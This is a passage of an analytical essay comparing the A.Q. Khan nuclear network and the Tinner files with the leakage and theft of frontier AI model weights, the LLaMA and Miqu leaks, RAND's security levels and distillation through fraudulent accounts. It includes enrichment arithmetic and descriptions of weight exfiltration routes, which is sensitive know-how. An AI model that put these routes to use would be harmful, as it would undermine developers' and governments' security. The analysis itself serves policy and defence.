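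In June 2009 the Federal Council decided to destroy the weapon pages at once and give the court descriptions of them. The Federal Criminal Court insisted on keeping the originals until the end of the case. On 9 July Müller arrived at federal police headquarters with a search warrant and armed cantonal police, but armed federal officers blocked his way. The two sides argued over a safe containing the storeroom key, and the senior federal officer sat on the safe. Müller took it but never got into the storeroom.

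The government then agreed to wait. Müller was eventually able to read most of the documents under strict conditions, but he never saw binder 10, which described the Tinners' work for the CIA.

Enough evidence survived for a conviction, but the destruction of the files helped the Tinners. In September 2012 the Federal Criminal Court reluctantly accepted their plea bargain. The judges thought the sentences, at about a fifth of the maximum, were too low, but a full trial might have collapsed for lack of evidence. They did not accept the family's work for the CIA as an important mitigating circumstance, because the Tinners would not give details and seemed to have acted mainly out of fear and for money. The presiding judge criticised both the destruction of the files and the United States' failure to provide legal assistance.

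In March 2013, after the verdicts became final, the government burned the rediscovered copies. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the weapon material came to 58 pages. Neue Zürcher Zeitung reports that a CIA officer also watched this burning.

### Why nobody could recall the files

Investigators had a much easier task with Libya's equipment. They could count the machines, compare them with payment and shipping records, seal them and load them onto a ship. Libya could even hand over the container of P-2 parts that arrived late. Libya's paper weapon documents also ended up outside the country under IAEA seal, although sealing one set does not rule out photocopies.

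Copying a file, including one that holds AI model weights, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An inspector can confirm that a drive has burned, but not that nobody copied it first. No one published a count of the Tinner copies. The family had its own drives, the CIA had held a copy since 2003, and Swiss police, prosecutors and courts had partial sets. Albright and Rietz add that the Swiss had shared evidence with the IAEA, foreign governments and outside advisers, none of whom had to obey a Swiss order to destroy it. Not every set included weapon plans, but the Swiss government could not account even for the copies in its own buildings.

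The number of copies matters less than who has them. A copy on a former middleman's laptop could be far more dangerous than one in a CIA vault. The seized computers and emails might have shown whom the Tinners had sent files to, so destroying this evidence probably made any stray copies harder to trace. It also did nothing about designs held by other members of the network in Dubai or elsewhere.

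Export law did little to control copies that stayed in Switzerland. Swiss officials told the Control Delegation in 2009 that private persons could lawfully keep centrifuge designs in the country and needed a licence only to take them across the border. The government was therefore denying its own magistrate custody of enrichment papers that any Swiss citizen could lawfully have kept.

The IAEA expert who examined the weapon pages in 2009 said they did not contain everything needed to build a bomb, and a buyer would still have needed the fissile material. But a missing file remains usable, and someone can add to it later. Albright and Rietz suspected in 2012 that the Tinners still had centrifuge and weapon designs, and wanted the American and Swiss governments to keep watching the family.

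## How much the buyers had gained by 2026

Nobody has shown that anyone used the copied files. How Khan's customers used the rest of his goods is easier to trace, because inspectors worked in Iran's plants for years and North Korea has published photographs of its own plants. Libya gave up its program before enriching any uranium. Iran and North Korea continued their programs for two decades after the network collapsed, and both built far more centrifuges than Khan sent them.

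### Iran before the June 2025 strikes

Iran began with the IR-1, its version of the P-1. It developed the IR-2m from the P-2, using carbon fibre rotor tubes instead of the steel ones that the network's workshops had been unable to make. By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten centrifuge models in four generations, according to RUSI.

Just before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades in two plants at Natanz and one at Fordow, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They contained more than 20,000 IR-1 and IR-2m centrifuges and the later IR-4 and IR-6 types. The network had sold Iran parts for 500 centrifuges. Even if all 500 had still been running, Iran would have made about 39 of every 40 machines itself.

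The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. About 85 percent of this was UF6 enriched to no more than 5 percent. Another 184.1 kilograms was enriched up to 20 percent, and 440.9 kilograms up to 60 percent. The IAEA later reported that inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 percent material. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced highly enriched uranium.

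The 60 percent uranium matters most because it needs so little further enrichment. If a cascade leaves waste at 20 percent, then by Dirac's formula it would need about 46 kilograms of this feed and 69 SWU to make the 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in Holdren's simple bomb. Making the same amount from natural uranium would take about 5,050 SWU. Iran had therefore done nearly 99 percent of the enrichment work, and had enough material for nine or ten bombs. Shafaq News, citing a Reuters report on the IAEA's findings, also put the number at about ten.

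With uranium already enriched to 60 percent, even a small plant is dangerous. Five hundred centrifuges, each with the IR-1's output of 0.8 SWU a year, would need more than twelve years to make enough uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but only about nine weeks from 60 percent material. Engineers would still have to connect the machines in a cascade suited to the richer gas, turn the product into metal and build the weapon. But the number of machines Iran bought in the 1990s, too few then for a serious programme, would now be enough for a hidden plant.

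### What the strikes left

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite pictures that the attacks had directly hit the underground halls at Natanz and had probably done very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuge parts. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran lost the use of nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

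That estimate leaves out any machines Iran had stored outside the known sites. Iran closed its component workshops to inspectors in February 2021 and had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. The agency therefore does not know how many centrifuges Iran made after that, and says it can never fully reconstruct the record.

Iran also had a fourth plant, which no inspector has seen. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA that it intended to set up an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in March that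 a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels.

Efforts to resume inspections have mostly failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked for access, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel began attacking again on 28 February. In early June inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station but could not enter any of the enrichment plants. The IAEA reported that month that it could say nothing about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

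Iran's capacity to enrich uranium in late 2026 is therefore unknown, though probably far below what it was before the strikes. Iran does not need another supplier like Khan to rebuild, because it has designed and made its own centrifuges for two decades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a place where it could start again.

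### North Korea's plants

In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker a plant that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges running. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors the year before, and the agency has since relied on satellite pictures and open sources such as state media.

North Korea has rapidly expanded its uranium enrichment facilities. At Kangson, its second enrichment site, near Pyongyang, it built an annex in 2024 and apparently began to operate it in January 2026. In June its leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a new plant whose location state media did not give. The IAEA matched photographs of it to a two-storey building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The building has cascades on both floors and could hold up to 28 of them. North Korea then began another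 extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

North Korea may have more enrichment sites. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants every day. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) refers to only two known plants besides the new one. Chung may have had intelligence about undisclosed sites, or he may have counted differently.

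VERTIC, a London research group that studies how to verify arms agreements, put North Korea's total capacity at 90,900 SWU a year after the new plant opened. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), that is enough to make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or 15 of Holdren's simple bombs. This capacity is nearly twice what Libya's 10,000 P-2s would have provided at full output. Kim has claimed capacity more than doubled in five years, which is plausible given the building work. But photographs do not show how fast the machines spin or how often they fail, so VERTIC's estimate could be well off.

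The Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had about 60 nuclear warheads. Khan's centrifuges do not account for all of them, because North Korea also makes plutonium in a reactor at Yongbyon.

### Could they have done it alone?

Other work supports Albright and Hinderstein's view that Iran would probably have failed without the network. In *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, Albright, Brannan and Stricker call it a common misperception that countries build nuclear weapons largely on their own. Most have depended heavily on foreign equipment, materials and know-how. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba also consider trade among newer nuclear states a serious threat and "far more extensive than previously recognized".

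Kemp disagrees, arguing that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". According to MIT News, he also found that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

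Kemp mainly describes what a determined state could do, while Albright and Hinderstein were judging what Iran would have done. In 1987 Iran was not very determined, and its three researchers achieved little even with Khan's drawings. Once it invested properly, it developed a series of centrifuge models without him, as Kemp would expect. But those models descend from designs Khan sold, so they do not prove that Iran could have started without help.

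Kemp's history also deals largely with countries that succeeded, so it is strong evidence that a small team can build a simple centrifuge but weaker evidence of how often small teams fail. He recognised that states such as Libya were held back by their institutions. A network has the most to offer such states, but they are also the least able to use what they buy.

*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) centres on this second point. Montgomery found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been "unable to significantly cut development times", and thought they lacked the tacit knowledge to make good use of their purchases. Because these buyers depended on a central supplier state, in Khan's case Pakistan, he wanted other governments to press that state with both rewards and credible threats. Reed College lists a later chapter by him, *Stop Helping Me: When Nuclear Assistance Impedes Nuclear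 Programs* (2013).

The cases of Iran and Libya mostly support Montgomery's argument. Iran spent much of the 1990s struggling with faulty parts, and Libya could not finish a cascade of nine machines. North Korea fits less well, because it went from perhaps two dozen machines around 2000 to a plant with about 2,000 in 2010. The coaching and plant visits that Musharraf described may have helped, but North Korea also had experienced weapons engineers. Montgomery's argument may hold for a buyer who mainly receives equipment, but much less for one who sends competent people to learn from the seller.

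A shortage of tacit knowledge is also temporary. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, a study published by the CIA, treats the time it takes to acquire such knowledge as time in which analysts and policymakers can think and act. Montgomery found in 2005 that Iran and North Korea had been slow, but neither had yet shown a plant that could enrich uranium in quantity. His finding still looks right, but it didn't indicate how far they would eventually get.

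### How many years the network saved

The history of the programmes allows only a rough estimate of how much the buyers gained. Iran ran its first test with UF6 twelve years after it got its first drawings, and four or five years after it bought parts in bulk. Both periods include the network's help, so estimating the gain requires comparing them with an unaided effort.

In 2003 Iran falsely claimed that it had developed its centrifuges without help in about six years. IAEA experts who had seen the plant at Natanz judged this impossible, which implies that some outside help had saved time. Before Libya bought from Khan, its own attempt had failed after about ten years, though its industrial base was much weaker than Iran's.

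This evidence is consistent with Khan's network having saved Iran between two and ten years. The saving would be near two years if Iran would have hired more engineers had nobody offered it a design, and near ten if it would have struggled as Libya did. These two comparisons are too imperfect to support a narrower range. No similar estimate is possible for North Korea, because nobody outside the country knows when it began its own centrifuge research or how far it had got before Khan's machines arrived.

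Other unknowns are more political than technical. Without Khan, Iran might have found another seller, since it had already asked several governments for nuclear help. It might also have dropped the idea, because its leaders had a purchase in mind when they approved the centrifuge project in 1987. Montgomery's chapter title suggests that years of repairing bad parts may have taken up engineers who would otherwise have learned to make good ones. Comparisons with other countries cannot settle these questions.

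A year saved also has no fixed value. If Iran had not reached its 2002 position until 2010, the United States and Iran would both have had different presidents, and inspectors would have had more time to find the programme, but the delay might also have changed nothing. Kemp wants policy to stop relying on delay and concentrate on why states seek the bomb. This is sensible for a state that can build centrifuges alone, but export controls and inspections still allow time to change its mind.

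### Terrorist buyers

The suspicion that the network helped al-Qaeda rests mainly on opportunity. Khan visited Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, and al-Qaeda had its base there until late 2001. Tenet reportedly called Khan "at least as dangerous as Osama bin Laden", according to Albright and Hinderstein. But no memo like Iraq's has surfaced, nor has any payment or component that would show a deal.

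In *Spreading the Bomb for Profit*, a review of Albright's later book, Weiss wrote that its chapter on "Al Qaeda's Bomb" "seriously oversells its content". Bin Laden had expressed interest in nuclear weapons, but al-Qaeda had none, and Weiss thought its most likely way to get one was to steal it, which would be very hard. Albright and colleagues maintain that illicit trade is the main route to nuclear weapons for terrorists as well as for most states.

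Weiss has the better argument about centrifuges. Libya had oil money, government buildings and hundreds of delivered machines, and it still enriched nothing. A group in hiding would have found the work even harder. But bomb designs fit on a disk, can be copied without a factory, and could help a group that had stolen highly enriched uranium. A sale of designs would also be the hardest to detect.

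Khan's associates would probably not have sold centrifuges to terrorists even if there had been no export laws, guards or inspectors, so the absence of a known sale doesn't show that these controls kept the technology away from terrorists. States could pay tens of millions of dollars and had somewhere to put a plant. A terrorist group offered less money and a greater risk that Western governments would hunt down everyone involved. Al-Qaeda may also never have asked. Any one of these reasons would be enough to explain why there is no known sale.

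The controls that should have prevented a sale to terrorists failed earlier, when private businessmen came to hold centrifuge drawings and weapon designs. Nobody stopped these men at a border with goods for a terrorist customer. Intelligence agencies might have noticed an attempt after 2000, when they were watching Khan closely, but they may have missed the sale of the warhead documents to Libya during the same period. The record is reassuring about what terrorists have acquired so far, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone could have denied them the technology.

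### Who might sell next

RUSI wrote in 2023 that the previous two decades had produced no network quite like Khan's, and none has come to light since. One reason may be that fewer buyers need a complete service. Iran and North Korea both went on to buy parts abroad themselves, using methods Khan had refined in the 1970s and 1980s. More companies can now make high-quality components, and more technical information is public. If Kemp is right that the basic machine is simple, a determined state has less reason to pay a dealer's prices or trust his parts.

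A successor could also exist undetected. Albright and colleagues point out that no one knows how many nuclear procurement operations there are. Most of them buy for a single state, as Khan's did at first. Weiss thought Khan's network had "more likely transformed" than disappeared, because European intelligence agencies had warned companies in 2005 about a large buying campaign by Pakistan's agents. That campaign is evidence that Pakistan was still buying, not that it has resumed selling, though Khan's case shows how buying can lead to selling.

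Analysts worry most often about North Korea because it has already exported nuclear technology. It helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 before it was finished. RUSI says it also supplied nuclear material to Libya through Khan's network, although the IAEA could not establish where Libya's uranium came from. North Korea also has working centrifuges, tested weapons, buyers who know the foreign suppliers, and a chronic need for money.

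A North Korean sale would probably differ from Khan's in that the country's leaders would approve it. RUSI expects this because their system leaves little room for a rogue official. Outsiders would then gain nothing by urging North Korea to audit its laboratories or vet its scientists, and would have to persuade or deter the government itself and intercept its shipments.

Khan's exports began when Pakistan changed to a better centrifuge and had old ones to spare. North Korean state media say the plant shown in June 2026 uses "more sophisticated technologies", so North Korea could also end up with old centrifuges to spare. For now, it seems to want all the capacity it has. It is extending its original plant while it opens new ones, and Kim has called for still more weapons material. It could, however, sell a copy of its designs and keep enriching with every machine it owns.

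## 2023–2026: who holds frontier model weights and how copies can get out

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, had reportedly cost up to nearly $200 million by 2024. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, someone with a stolen copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The developer can no longer limit or monitor what they do with the model.

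Many developers, including Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies, have published the weights of some of their models for anyone to download, so guarding individual copies of those models is pointless. Security matters for models whose weights the developer keeps private, including the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Who has the file and who only uses the model

Most people and companies that use a private frontier model never have its weights. They send it questions through a website or a programming interface (API), and the model runs on machines they do not control. A few kinds of organisation outside the developer do have the weights.

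Cloud companies are the largest of these holders. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, a service that offers other companies' models, once a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies it into accounts that its staff operate and the developer cannot enter. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and has long-term rights to use them. Both companies need the weights on their hardware to serve customers, who get only the model's answers.

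Some customers run a model in their own data centres. Google began to offer its Gemini models this way in 2025, with a protection called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a shielded part of the processor. The customer physically has the file but, if the protection works, cannot read the weights or make a usable copy.

Outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, usually get access to a running model, sometimes with some of its safeguards switched off. They can look for dangerous abilities without having the weights.

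The US National Security Agency (NSA) also examines models before their release. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that this oversight works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. But the NSA could examine models on the developer's servers, so its role is not evidence that it holds any weights.

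### The delivery to Los Alamos

The best-documented government holder is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, Microsoft would help, and researchers from the two other American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the system.

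That May, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage van der Weij quotes from Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

Neither organisation mentions briefcases or weights in its own statements, so the details of the delivery rest on Keating's report. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado's processors and that the machine was now on a classified network. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms that the company "deployed advanced reasoning models" there. A computer cannot run a model on its own processors without the weights, so the laboratory's statement is good evidence that the laboratory had a copy.

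The statements leave out who can read the file, whether it is encrypted while in use, and whether OpenAI can require its return. Scientists at three laboratories can use the model but may not be able to copy it. The machine's administrators are more likely to be able to. They work at a site that a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the US government, so even this delivery to a state put the weights in a contractor's care.

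A classified network protects the copy well against ordinary hackers, but less well against someone with a clearance and a job at the laboratory. RAND expected the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Their size does help when a thief has to send the file over a monitored network, but the briefcases show that it is a much smaller obstacle for someone who can carry storage drives out of the building.

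OpenAI has since released much stronger models than o3, so a leak of this copy would matter less in late 2026 than it would have in 2025. But Grider, who works at the laboratory, told Keating he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on" the system. Users who depend on a model will want its successors, and each upgrade would mean another delivery of weights close to the frontier at the time.

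### Two leaks through authorised recipients

RAND counts one definite leak that the developer of a leading model could not undo, and possibly a second. It cites press reports about a model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Both developers had deliberately given the weights to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, companies, public bodies and civil society groups could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case for non-commercial research. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan, and users began to download them from one another's computers. About a week later a programmer published software that could run a small version on an ordinary laptop.

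Meta said some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it did not publicly name the source of the leak. It sent takedown notices, including one to the software site GitHub about a program that helped people download the weights. Such notices work on companies that obey copyright law, but they could not remove the copies already on private computers. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta criticising how little it had done to prevent the leak. The next month Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

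Mistral had given its model to far fewer people. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and testers soon noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2 so it could start working with a few selected customers.

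Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file. The company could be relaxed about the leak because it had newer models and because the leaked one was built on weights that Meta had already published. Mensch also said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to a particular recipient. A watermark may deter a customer who expects to be caught, but it does not let the developer recover a leaked file.

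Meta approved many researchers it barely knew to receive its weights, while Mistral chose a few paying customers with whom it had contracts. Mistral's approach reduced the number of people who could leak the model, but an employee of one customer still leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own systems.

### The record on theft

No theft of frontier model weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026, whereas these leaks have been. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

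This is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds. Owners may not notice that someone has copied a file, and RAND reports that most of the skilled, persistent groups that carry out such attacks stay undetected for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

Companies can also keep quiet about a breach. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had read internal discussions at OpenAI in early 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. A company that discovered a theft of weights would have stronger reasons to tell the government, and perhaps also to avoid publicity.

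Courts have dealt with insiders who took AI secrets other than model weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, lists several incidents. The most serious involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing trade secrets while setting up an AI company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen documents described the chips and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains its models.

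The same report mentions Yahoo's lawsuit against an engineer over source code for its advertising business, which was not a frontier model either. In a third incident, an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training. Nothing was stolen, but the intern apparently had enough access to change the training code.

Stolen know-how can still be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, these techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who learned two years' worth of them could therefore train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power. They would still have to do that training, whereas someone who stole the weights would already have a trained model.

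Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but techniques exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in conversation. This may be why the known insider cases concern designs and code, though thefts of weights may have gone undetected.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that models a company uses but has not released are valuable targets and can also give a malicious employee powerful tools for doing damage. Still, according to the paper, stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. A public model has to run on enough servers for all its customers, which usually means more copies in more places.

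### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry to work out how a developer might protect its weights. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. To claim a level, a developer must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures on insiders | Measures on suppliers and other third parties |
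|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | Check the reputation of outside software |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None aimed at a malicious insider with authorised access | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Strict control of access and an insider-threat programme | Bring suppliers up to the developer's own standard |
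| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | A stronger programme, with occasional tests of employees' integrity | Prevent third-party access and vet investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone | Use only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 makes the most difference against insider threats. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2 but does not include them among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, so a developer could meet that level in full and still be vulnerable to theft by a disgruntled engineer. At SL3, the developer must give fewer people access to the weights, require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and let authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. These limits need not stop most staff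 from doing their jobs, because using a model rarely requires reading the whole weight file.

The experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some thought that no developer could secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better software interfaces can ease the conflict, since a researcher who can run experiments on a model but can't copy it is much less of a risk.

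SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. At one megabyte a second, for example, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. The experts disagreed about this measure too, with some considering it very useful and others expecting it to fail or seriously disrupt legitimate work.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" to achieve. It would require keeping the weights, apart from the copies serving customers, on a network with no outside connection. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. A few thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

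RAND wrote these levels for AI developers, and a developer's level does not automatically apply to copies held elsewhere. RAND warns that a thief can bypass otherwise comprehensive security by finding a less secure copy. If a developer at SL4 sends its weights to a customer at SL2, an attacker can target the customer instead. RAND includes customers' own data centres among the environments that need protection, but a developer has to enforce that protection by contract or build it into the hardware.

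Some of the necessary hardware was still unfinished in 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers what AI security most needed. The paper ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. It also calls for better vetting of people with access to sensitive AI systems. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that some of their recommendations could bring it business. That conflict of interest is more relevant to the recommendations on testing and auditing than to those on hardware.

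### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but they did not agree on a security level. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most of these frameworks were voluntary. Some developers commit to security that can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others have not publicly committed to any particular level.

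Google DeepMind's framework has used RAND's security levels directly since 2025, with stricter levels for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's standard from the same year covered insider threats from employees in general, but not from those who already had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Those are the people best placed to take a copy. Anthropic did disclose this gap, which a vaguer promise would have hidden.

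Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company keeps its promises. Publishing every detail of a security system would help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable, but an independent auditor could inspect the system in private. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked developing audit methods seventh in importance. An audit of a developer's own buildings would miss the copies at cloud companies, government laboratories and customers, unless the auditor were allowed to visit those too.

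### Distillation: ability without the weights

A rival can obtain some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a leak when someone does it to another company's model without permission. The rival still has to pay to train the new model, which has its own weights and is usually weaker than the original.

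Restrictions on customers do not always prevent distillation, because companies can get access through intermediaries. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, such companies buy access to frontier models from proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

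That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. RAND's SL3 measures include limiting how many requests a user can make with the same credentials, but this would do little against a buyer who spreads the work over thousands of accounts. The developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together, and the reseller stands between it and the real customer.

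In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six firms based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Because the campaigns targeted four companies, the problem was not confined to one company's weak controls.

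Nobody has shown how much the Chinese companies gained. Their own engineering must account for part of their progress, because answers from Claude are of little use to a company that cannot train a good model itself.

The law is also less clear on distillation than on stolen weights. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A developer that discovers a distillation campaign can close the accounts involved, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected and any model it has trained on them.

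## What the Khan case implies for leaks of model weights

An AI developer that can't keep out the best state hackers can still try to keep out everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends this approach. It says AI companies should be able to stop well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders who would release a model because they believe technology should be free, but describes stopping a superpower as implausible.

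They argue that closing every route to a superpower's spies could take years, and that AI companies would have to do without many of their researchers. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, they write. They also argue that a rival government could do harm with a stolen copy of a model, but that if the weights became public, terrorists could have them too, and terrorists are far more likely to make a biological weapon.

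The goal of this tiered form of denial is to keep the weights from terrorists and rogue insiders altogether, while accepting that a superpower may get them.

### When a superpower has a copy

Although Pakistan was not a superpower, it had stolen designs, and from 1981 the United States in practice tolerated its enrichment programme. Whether anyone else got the technology then depended largely on how well Pakistan controlled its own laboratory. A superpower that stole a model's weights would likewise become a new holder, with its own engineers and contractors. Tiered denial would then depend on the thief's security against insiders, which the original developer could neither inspect nor set terms for.

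Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-interest to solve much of this problem. They argue that no state gains if terrorists get hold of dangerous AI, which is also why the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. This is a good reason to think a superpower would guard a stolen model better than Pakistan guarded its old centrifuges. But Pakistan also had little to gain and much to lose from arming Libya. KRL escaped outside checks because the weapons programme was kept secret, and a government hiding a stolen model would have the same reason to avoid outside checks.

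They also cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an agreement that united the powers in keeping fissile material from terrorists, but it imposed no duties on private sellers such as Khan's suppliers.

The Khan case weakens the argument for the tiered policy but doesn't refute it. One well-guarded stolen copy is still much less dangerous than weights that anyone can download. But planners should not treat theft by a superpower as a contained loss, because each theft adds another holder that may leak the weights.

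Aiming higher might also burden developers less than Hendrycks and colleagues fear. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, says that even the highest of its five security levels would not require isolating a whole company. The strictest rules would apply only to the small groups that work directly on the frontier models. But Nevo adds that nobody has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet while ensuring that its weights can't be extracted. A developer might therefore protect its master copy against states while the copies that serve customers remain exposed.

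### What carries over

Published comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often focus on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens AI chips to uranium, because both are hard to produce and governments can regulate them. The paper calls the analogy imperfect but encouraging, and sees no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Khan's network is a partial parallel, although applying its history to weights is an inference beyond the paper's argument.

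Khan was hard to control at KRL because Pakistan needed him. AI developers also have people they can't easily do without, such as the administrators who keep the servers running. These administrators need broad access, and a manager who questions them may delay a product. The parallel is loose, since Khan also chose his own deputies and the guards reported to him. It is closest when the team that controls the weights also keeps the records of who has accessed them.

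Hendrycks and colleagues worry particularly about insiders with strong convictions. Khan resented Western control of nuclear technology, but he also wanted money, so he needed buyers. About twelve years passed between his theft and his first known sale. An insider who acts on principle needs no buyer and can publish the weights the day he takes them, with no negotiations or payments for an intelligence agency to notice.

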